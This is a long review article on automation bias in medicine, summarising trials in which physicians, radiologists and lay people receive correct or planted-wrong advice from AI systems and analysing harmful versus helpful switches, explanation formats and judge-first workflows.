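A chatbot gives reasons for a wrong diagnosis, which a doctor can read and judge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025, later published in *NEJM AI*) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult an answer from ChatGPT-4o for each, as well as conventional sources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six answers for half the physicians and left the answers unaltered for the other half.

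Three physicians who didn't know each participant's group scored the diagnostic reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered answers averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered answers and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Both differences were statistically significant.

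The average of 14 points understates how much a wrong answer lowered the scores of those who read it. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. If the rest were unaffected, those who consulted it lost around 40 points on the altered cases.

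The trial had no unaided group, so these losses, like the drop in the mammography experiment, include the help that correct answers would have given. Training did not fully protect the physicians. It may have helped, but the trial can't show by how much because it had no untrained group. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up with 72 trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, found that scores were 7.6 points higher when accuracy ratings accompanied the answers.

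### Automation or simply wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, objected that the trial in Pakistan shows the effect of wrong information, not automation. A doctor who reads a plausible falsehood in a textbook, or hears one from a colleague, may reason just as badly. To show that automation is the cause, researchers would have to tell some participants that the same wrong answers came from a human.

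The trial lacked such a group. In its public registration, *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar (2025) interpreted a larger difference in scores as stronger automation bias, but whether automation bias caused the difference is the point in dispute. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with residents in breast imaging, has the same problem. It counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, although a resident could have reached the same wrong answer alone.

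*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and written advice, and the advice was wrong for two of them. Some participants were told that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but human experts had written all of it.

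Both groups of physicians were roughly 40 percentage points more accurate after correct advice than after wrong advice, and labelling the advice as AI-generated made no reliable difference to their accuracy. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI system had produced it, but their diagnoses showed no sign of that scepticism. Surveys that ask doctors how much they trust AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much its advice influences them.

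This is good evidence for the objection, though not conclusive. The results were imprecise enough that the experiment could easily have missed a label effect that raised or lowered the odds of a correct diagnosis by half. A later experiment with the same materials is evidence against the objection. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians diagnosed more accurately when it was labeled as coming from AI. They apparently gave it more weight. The researchers mention earlier findings that people forgive an AI system's error less readily than a human's. Participants in the first experiment had seen errors and those in the second had not, so the AI label may help only while the advice remains correct.

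Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are therefore probably right that wrong advice from any credible source would cause most of this loss. This matters less than it may seem for deciding whether an AI system should contradict an expert, because harmful switches count the same in the break-even formula whatever their psychological cause. A missed tumour does the patient the same harm even if a human colleague would also have misled the radiologist.

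How advice reaches doctors may matter more than who gives it. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically ask a colleague for an opinion after looking at the case themselves. Software can attach an opinion to every case before the doctor has formed one. Wrong advice from AI could therefore mislead doctors about far more patients than wrong advice from a colleague, even if both were equally persuasive.

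### Who resists wrong advice

Experience protected radiologists to some degree. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists chose the right category for almost half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, more than twice the share of inexperienced radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues also measured how much the radiologists raised their ratings when the suggested category was too high. This bias score averaged 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

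The brain-aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues took real mistakes by the program from a clinic's records instead of inventing false findings. The scans were chosen so that half contained at least one such mistake. Three radiologists at each level of experience judged the ten wrongly marked vessels, giving 30 judgements per group.

Without the program, the groups were about equally sure that these vessels were healthy. The inexperienced readers rated an aneurysm as "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 judgements, the moderately experienced in 18 and the very experienced in 19. When readers saw the program's marks, the count fell to 7 among the inexperienced and 14 among the moderately experienced, though the second drop could be chance. It stayed at 19 among the very experienced. Because the groups started out about equally sure, weaker first judgements alone don't explain why the inexperienced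 readers changed their ratings more. The marks also raised the number of follow-up MRI scans the inexperienced readers recommended for these healthy vessels from 9 to 21, while the number among the very experienced went from 8 to 6.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the program. Alone they found 69% of the real aneurysms, and with the program they found all of them. For three readers and 12 aneurysms, that is about 11 more detections. The program also led them to recommend 12 more unnecessary MRI scans, but no more catheter examinations for the falsely marked vessels. If a missed aneurysm is much worse than an unneeded scan, they were right to follow the program's markings. The very experienced readers already found 94% of the aneurysms alone, so they had little to gain from the program, and their performance did not get worse with it.

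Outside radiology, the benefit of experience is less clear. Goddard found that general practitioners with less clinical experience changed their prescriptions more often, but did not make harmful switches more often. Her data included only about 27 harmful switches, so she could have missed a real difference. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared student and qualified radiographers who used a weak AI system on X-rays of the arm and hand. On images that showed an injury or disease, the system's feedback reduced the accuracy of the students but not of the qualified radiographers.

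Training in the specific task may matter more than seniority. Among the physicians in internal and emergency medicine whom Gaube and colleagues tested, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, compared with 28% of the radiologists. Wrong advice never misled 17% of these physicians and 28% of the radiologists. Gaube and colleagues call participants who were misled every time "susceptible" and those who never were "critical", as if these were lasting traits. But each participant received only two pieces of wrong advice. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each one, 25% would have failed both times and 25% would have resisted both times, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics measured predicted who would be susceptible. If a hospital used a short test of this kind to identify susceptible radiologists, the results would mostly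 reflect chance.

### Learning from patients that the AI system is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on whether physicians discover an AI system's errors by seeing what happens to their patients. The participants, 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second, were recruited online and reported working as doctors. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and learned immediately whether that patient recovered.

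The classification did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians nonetheless treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 51.0 for the rest.

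Part of this error is reasonable. Physicians treated an average of about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a difference of 14 percentage points or more between the two recovery rates about a third of the time. Physicians who began with some trust in the classification therefore had no strong reason to stop trusting it.

That defence is weaker for the second experiment, in which the drug had no effect and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. An average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, enough to suspect that the drug made little difference. The correct rating was 0, but the physicians gave averages of 67.6 and 47.2. They again treated the supposedly sensitive patients more often (78% against 37%).

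These physicians had made no earlier judgement of their own, so they could not make harmful switches. But the experiments suggest that experts will not reliably learn from experience which of a system's claims to distrust, even with faster and more complete feedback than most clinics could provide. AI probably had little to do with this. In the same team's earlier experiments, lay participants made both mistakes with a classification that the researchers had not attributed to AI. People often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and they believe in it more strongly when a label leads them to expect success in particular cases.

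### From planted errors to everyday practice

The experiments with an unaided baseline or a recorded first answer show that wrong advice causes clinicians to give up correct judgements. They don't measure how often this happens in hospitals, because that depends on how often the advice is wrong, and the researchers chose that rate. They made 13% of the chest X-ray labels wrong, 25% of the advice in the experiment with human and AI labels, and 30% in the mammography and general-practice experiments. The medical students' decision support failed in half the scenarios that included it.

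The results depend heavily on the share of planted errors. If Goddard's advice had been wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%, and the doctors had followed it just as often, they would have abandoned a right prescription in about 0.9% of decisions instead of 5.2%. They would have switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in about 18% of decisions instead of 13%. When wrong advice contradicted a right prescription, doctors abandoned the prescription 34% of the time. That rate is more useful for prediction than the overall 5.2%, but it could also change, because doctors might follow a more accurate system more readily. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which highly reliable automation made people worse at noticing its failures, and they decline to infer any real-world rate from their own results.

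Radiologists who see frequent false alarms will probably learn to discount a program's findings. Kim and colleagues estimated how an aneurysm program with typical accuracy would perform in ordinary practice, where about 2% of people have an aneurysm. It would produce a false finding on about 16% of scans, and only one in nine of its positive results would be real. The readers in Munich had no chance to learn this, because the researchers had introduced the program with five examples in which it was right. Dratsch and colleagues likewise began with ten correct suggestions. Both experiments may therefore overstate how readily radiologists follow a program whose record they know.

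It is also unclear how the absence of real patients affects the results. Clinicians may take less care when a mistake harms nobody, or more care than usual because researchers are watching. Kim and colleagues suspect that their readers examined the vessels more thoroughly than they would on a busy day. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had only a frontal image and no patient history, so they had less evidence than usual to weigh against a wrong label. Sánchez therefore treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, and calls an effect "demonstrated" only when randomised or prospective studies have shown it with a suitable comparison group.

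The choice of cases may distort the results more than any of this. A researcher can plant an error on any case, including one that almost every expert gets right. The four cancers that Bernstein and colleagues labelled normal were easy cases, which the radiologists missed only 2.7% of the time when they worked alone. A real program is more likely to miss the faint tumours that radiologists also miss, and if a radiologist has already overlooked a tumour, the program's error can't turn a correct judgement into a wrong one.

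## Studies of clinicians working with an AI system's own errors

In other studies, clinicians see the unaltered output of a real AI system, including its mistakes. These studies give a better idea than those with planted errors of how harmful switches compare with helpful ones. Most still use written cases or stored images, and researchers often pick difficult ones, so the mix of patients differs from that of an ordinary clinic.

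### Diagnosis with a language model

Early trials found that access to a language model made little difference to doctors' average performance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases when a researcher used a carefully refined prompt. Radiologists who tried a language model in 2023 for *The virtual reference radiologist* also improved only slightly, from 75.4% to 78.3%.

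Goh and colleagues did not record what the physicians thought before they consulted GPT-4, so the small average difference could be the net result of switches in both directions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases and scoring with 70 physicians, and recorded first answers for some of them. These physicians pasted the whole case into a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, instead of writing their own questions as in the earlier study. The model produced five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, listed where these agreed and disagreed with the physician's answers, and criticised each diagnosis.

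Twenty-seven of the physicians saw the AI system's opinion first. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted their answers and the case into the system and decided whether to revise. The first group averaged 85%. The second averaged 75% before seeing the system's opinion and 82% after deciding whether to revise. The system alone averaged 87%, which was not reliably better than either group's final score. GPT-4 had done about as well by itself in the 2024 trial, so a stronger model doesn't explain why these physicians gained more. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow, though their participants also had more experience with language models.

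The physicians who answered first could earn up to four points per case for the final diagnosis and next steps. After they saw the AI system's opinion, their score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These published counts add up to 147, one more than the number of cases analysed.) The rises were also larger, totalling 102 points, while the falls totalled 13 and all but one were a single point. The physicians had full marks in 61 cases before seeing the opinion, so their scores rose in about 61% of the cases where they could.

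The 12 falls in score may not all be harmful switches. The paper does not report whether the AI system was wrong in those cases, and a physician can lose a point by replacing a good next step with a weaker one while keeping the right diagnosis.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 physicians, most of them kidney specialists, up to ten difficult cases and let them list three diagnoses for each. One group then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise the list. When the first list was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the physicians corrected it in 85 of 178 cases (48%). Only 1 of 69 lists that had been right became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

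The second rate, 1.5%, seems to understate how often physicians gave up a right answer when GPT-5 contradicted it, because the 69 lists appear to include every right first answer, even those that GPT-5 agreed with. GPT-5 alone was right on 77% of the cases. If its errors had been spread evenly, it would have contradicted about 16 of the 69 right answers, and one harmful switch in 16 is about 6%. GPT-5 probably made fewer errors on the cases that physicians got right, which would make the rate higher still, but any rate based on a single switch is very uncertain.

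The scoring also makes harmful switches unlikely, because a list of three diagnoses counts as right if any one of them is right. A physician can therefore add GPT-5's wrong suggestion while keeping her own correct diagnosis, which isn't possible for a doctor who must choose one treatment.

In this trial, physicians who were about to see GPT-5's suggestion first listed the right diagnosis in 25% of cases, compared with 37% for those who worked without AI. Some of that gap may be chance, but people who know that help is coming may also put less effort into a first answer. The AI group ended at 57.5%, which was 32 percentage points above its own first answers but only 20 above the group without AI. Everett and colleagues also used first answers as their baseline, but their trial shows little sign of the same problem. Their physicians' first answers scored about as well as those of the unaided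 physicians who had solved the same cases in 2024.

Doctors will also change treatment decisions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain and asked four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physicians received advice from GPT-4 and could revise it. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% when the actor was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the actor was a Black woman.

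The published results do not include how many physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Few could have done so on the question with the largest gains, because only 12% initially chose the right answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% preferred a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers put the same question to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have supported physicians in the most common mistake.

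### When the AI system anchors on the doctor

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first opinion one encounters. Everett and colleagues found a similar effect in the AI system itself. They drew a random sample of 58 cases, half from each workflow, and checked how often the system's five diagnoses included all three of the clinician's. When the system went second, it received the clinician's answers along with the case, and the researchers told it to disregard them when forming its own opinion. Its diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48% of these cases, compared with 3% when it went first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

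Such a list is less useful as a second opinion. If three of the five places repeat diagnoses the doctor has already named, only two remain for diagnoses she has overlooked. She may also mistake the overlap for independent confirmation when the system has partly copied her. Because the copying leads to fewer contradictions, she is less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis but also less likely to discover that hers is wrong.

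The analysis was small and the researchers had not planned it. Some of the overlap may be harmless, because the model had to criticise the clinician's diagnoses and may have listed them to do so. Still, designers can avoid the problem by having the model give its answer before it sees the doctor's. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups of humans and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because they made different errors. An AI system that has seen the doctor's answer is more likely to repeat the doctor's errors.

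### Breast screening

In most screening studies the software has no access to the radiologist's opinion, so any influence is by the software on the radiologist. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, had three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed it if either had flagged it. Six weeks later they repeated the process with a commercial AI program, which marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a score.

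With the program, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. The share of cancers they detected fell from 81% to 75%. But the share of healthy women they recalled for further tests also fell, from 33% to 14%. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds, so they may have been searching the images less thoroughly themselves.

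Much of the improvement for healthy women comes from the study's artificial mix of cases. When the hospital first screened these women, its radiologists recalled only 2% of the healthy ones and 61% of those with cancer. The study's radiologists probably noticed how common cancer was in their list and became more suspicious. The program flagged a mammogram only if its score exceeded a cutoff, which an earlier study had chosen to match the average radiologist in ordinary screening. It therefore flagged few healthy women and moved the study's radiologists back towards ordinary screening standards. Where radiologists already clear 98% of healthy women, a program can't prevent many unnecessary recalls, but it could still lead them to dismiss some correct suspicions.

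Across individual readings, the radiologists withdrew 168 flags and added 6. If they had only been inconsistent from one session to the next, the two numbers should have been closer. About two thirds of the withdrawals were correct. The table adds up the two readings of each mammogram, grouped by what the radiologist had seen on the image. Images with more than one sign appear in more than one row.

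| Sign on the mammogram | Flags withdrawn | Woman was healthy | Woman had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium deposits | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| Mass | 73 | 44 | 29 |
| Asymmetry | 34 | 30 | 4 |
| Distorted tissue | 46 | 36 | 10 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that radiologists wrongly withdrew flags more often for subtle signs, such as asymmetry and distorted tissue, than for calcium deposits. Their counts show only that withdrawals in general were more common for subtle signs. Radiologists seldom withdrew a flag for calcium deposits, but 12 of those 17 withdrawals were wrong.

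The radiologists' own certainty protected them better. Of the 168 withdrawn flags, 161 were on mammograms that the radiologist had put in the lowest category of suspicion that led to a flag. Radiologists almost never withdrew a flag on a mammogram they had rated highly suspicious. The harmful switches in this study were therefore mostly away from correct but hesitant judgements.

Radiologists can also check the program's readings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists were second readers for 220 women. The first reader's marks came from an AI program in about half the cases and from another radiologist in the rest. The two kinds of marks looked identical, and the researchers revealed the source only half the time. Across all 1,760 double readings, the second readers corrected 213 of 446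 wrong first readings (48%) and overturned 68 of 1,314 right ones (5%).

The second readers' odds of reaching a correct final decision were about twice as high when a wrong first opinion came from AI as when it came from a human. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of AI. Another explanation is that the program's mistakes were easier to spot. The effect came mainly from the program's false alarms, and the second readers rejected 63% of those for large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those for benign masses. In half the cases, they were not told whether they were checking a program or a colleague. Telling them the source did make some difference, raising the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

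The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%). The AI raised many more false alarms than the human first readers, and the second readers did not catch enough of them to offset the excess.

### Do computer aids hinder the best readers?

Older mammography programs only marked places for a radiologist to look at again. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a British study in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms with and without such a program. The original study found no significant effect on average. The reanalysis grouped the readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases unaided, and the cancers by how many readers had missed them.

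For the 44 less discriminating readers, the program raised the detection of relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points, a net gain of about 32 detections in nearly 2,000 readings. For the 6 best readers, it lowered the detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points (confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), a net loss of about 13 detections in 90 readings. The program had failed to mark most of the difficult cancers, so the best readers may have taken the missing marks as reassurance. A study summarised by the trade publication Patient Care found a similar pattern. Doctors using the software found 30.1% of the cancerous masses it left unmarked, compared with 37.4% without it.

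The claim about the best readers is weaker than the claim about unmarked cancers. The top six performers on a test were partly lucky that day, so they will tend to do worse next time with or without a computer, an effect called regression to the mean. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because readers' discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with how many cancers they found. But the correlation only narrowly missed significance. The researchers also chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the data, and they call the analysis exploratory.

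Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show how regression to the mean can mislead. They analysed 140 radiologists who had estimated the probability of 15 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, with and without AI. When they used the same X-rays to measure both a radiologist's skill and the benefit of AI, the weakest radiologists seemed to benefit most. When they measured skill on one set of X-rays and the benefit on another, the relationship was no longer significant. Povyakalo and colleagues did not separate their cases in this way, so their finding about the six best readers needs confirmation.

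The effect of AI varied between radiologists, from a 1.4-point fall in average error to a 1.3-point rise on a scale from 0 to 100. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. This is consistent with the experiments in which wrong advice misled inexperienced radiologists more, because they could also gain more from right advice, which would leave their net benefit about the same as everyone else's.

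The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. Radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average when the prediction was within 20 points of the reference, and grew by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80, although predictions that far off were very rare. Predictions that were too high also did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. Yu and colleagues warn that this difference may have several causes, such as how likely the disease was to begin with.

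### Human–AI teams across many studies

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most comprehensive summary, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

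When people were more accurate than the AI, the human-AI team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the team fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 but still beat the people by 0.74. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one group of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

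This is encouraging for experts who know their field better than the system does. A hospital that could let the AI system decide alone should compare the doctor and system together with the system alone. If a doctor has to make the decision anyway, the relevant comparison is with the doctor alone, and by that standard the system helped on average, whether it or the person was stronger. But the participants in these experiments included students and online workers as well as doctors.

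Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), who were apparently not clinicians, adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. But they were no less accurate than unaided people on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers had selected questions on which the AI had low confidence, and people seldom knew the answers to those anyway.

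Later meta-analyses of medical imaging address narrower questions. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), on a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found that, after adjusting for the type of scan, junior doctors with AI still diagnosed less accurately than senior doctors with AI. Neither result separates switches to a correct diagnosis from switches to an incorrect one.

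Measured gains can also depend on who decides the right answers. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis on knee X-rays. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against labels from a public database. The AI had been trained on labels from the same database, so it could have learned their mistakes. A separate panel of radiologists judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify. On the remaining 27, the gain was only 2.4 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The students had no medical training, but the ear-disease study by Yi and colleagues, which tested clinicians, also scored its AI system against the kind of labels used to train it.

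### Should the expert judge first?

Many designers propose that experts commit to a judgement before they see the AI system's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites research in which this requirement reduced over-reliance, because it made people think about the problem instead of starting from the machine's solution. The trial by Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to see the AI system's opinion before or after giving their own, and found no advantage in judging first. Overall scores were 3 percentage points higher when physicians saw the AI system's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps were 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16.

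There are two likely reasons. The AI system was more accurate than the unaided physicians, so those who stayed close to its advice usually benefited. When the system answered second, it had already received the physician's answers and partly repeated them, so its advice may have been less useful. The trial therefore changed both the order and the advice. It did not test having the physician and the system answer independently before their answers were compared.

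If judging first makes people more stubborn, whether that helps depends on how often they are right. Suppose it lowers the rates of both helpful and harmful switches by 20 percentage points, and that the expert's and the system's errors are independent. If the expert is right 75% of the time and the system 90%, the system could correct the expert in 22.5 of every 100 cases and mislead her in 7.5. Judging first would then prevent 4.5 helpful switches and 1.5 harmful ones. If the expert is instead right 95% of the time, it would prevent 0.9 helpful switches and 1.9 harmful ones. With equal stakes, judging first would therefore help only the more accurate expert. It would be worthwhile more often if it protected right answers more than wrong ones. Everett and colleagues could not measure this, because the physicians who saw the AI system's opinion first had no earlier answer to switch from.

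Experts who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice can still be persuaded by it. The kidney specialists and other physicians in the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues revised 47% of their lists. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, evaluators changed their treatment decisions after AI advice in 57% of lung cancer cases and 47% of liver cancer cases. Individual rates for lung cancer ranged from 0% to 100%. Nobody knew the best treatment for each patient, so these changes can't be classified as helpful or harmful. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested emergency physicians on detecting collapsed lungs. After the AI alert, they ordered a CT scan for about two thirds of the subtle cases they had initially missed. The researchers included only images that the AI had read correctly, so the study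 could not detect harmful changes caused by AI errors.

Medical Xpress' *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection* (2013) describes a mammography program that hid its marks and scores until the reader asked about a particular spot. Readers detected more malignant masses with it than with the usual prompts, which appear unasked. Because such a program can contradict a radiologist only about places she already finds suspicious enough to query, it spares her most of its false alarms but can't alert her to a tumour anywhere else.

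## Experiments that vary how and when the AI system contradicts

Researchers have changed how a system's advice reaches experts by hiding its marks until the reader asks about a spot, explaining the advice, displaying the system's confidence, making users pause before they decide, or withholding doubtful advice. Any of these designs can improve decisions by helping people tell right advice from wrong. If the system is usually right, a design can also improve decisions just by making people follow all its advice more often. But they then follow more of its errors too, and the gain shrinks if the system becomes less accurate.

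Researchers can tell these effects apart by subtracting the share of wrong advice that people follow from the share of right advice they follow. The difference is zero for someone who accepts advice at random, and 100 percentage points for someone who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong. A design that raises both shares equally leaves the difference unchanged.

### Splitting the advice into parts

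An AI system that judges the price of a used car can use the photographs, the technical specifications or both. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use such a system's advice better if they also see what it concluded from each source. The 240 participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars.

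| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference (points) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

The fullest display raised the share of right decisions by about 5 points over the plain verdict. Participants accepted more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%), so they were only slightly better at telling the two apart. If the AI had been right about only half of the cars and participants had behaved the same way, they would have made 55.8% right decisions with the plain verdict and 56.4% with the fullest display. Almost the whole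 gain therefore depended on the AI being right more often than wrong. All four groups would have made more right decisions by copying every verdict.

The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdict from the photographs matched the one from the specifications. Participants took this agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not. The mistake was understandable, because agreement probably is a good sign in many real systems. Participants who ignored disagreement were right to do so here, but they would miss a useful warning from a system whose verdicts conflict more often when it is wrong.

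### Does stated reasoning help experts catch errors?

Radiologists can check an AI's explanation against their training. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

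Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Those who saw a list of diagnoses were not reliably more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a model's stated reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

Their figures support this conclusion only if the reasoning is compared with the list. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning, 30.6% with the single diagnosis and 80.0% with the list, counting only its top entry. The reasoning therefore made them no better at rejecting wrong answers than the single diagnosis did. It may even have made them less critical. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation, radiologists'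 answers matched it 94.0% of the time with the full reasoning and 81.2% with the short output. They were right to accept those diagnoses, but this doesn't suggest that they were looking for flaws in the argument.

Part of the advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases with reasoning and 15 with a single diagnosis, and it ranked the right diagnosis first in 13 of its lists. On the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with the reasoning, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. An analysis of all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's errors did favour the reasoning, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped radiologists.

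The poor result for the list is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. But the list's top entry was wrong in seven cases, while the diagnosis given with reasoning was wrong in four, so the two groups of radiologists did not face the same errors. If the finding holds up, a system that disputes a doctor's diagnosis should be careful about offering a long list of alternatives.

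Explanations have also had modest effects on dermatologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), a system pointed out the features that dermatologists look for. This raised clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not make them more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a small improvement in accuracy among 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% with plain AI advice to 82.7% with explanations. Of these, 34 did better with the explanations and 20 did worse.

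In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared AI answers to 315 cases. In 84% of cases, they preferred the reasoning of a model that visibly looked up guidelines and used other tools, but they ranked some of its wrong answers highest.

### Fluent explanations in skin diagnosis

Lay people respond more strongly to explanations. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026), 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI system was right about 10 of the 12. When participants saw only a prediction and a confidence level, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points if the system was right and fell by 14.6 points if it was wrong. When a language model explained the prediction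 in plain prose, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1. Heat maps and similar example images had effects between these.

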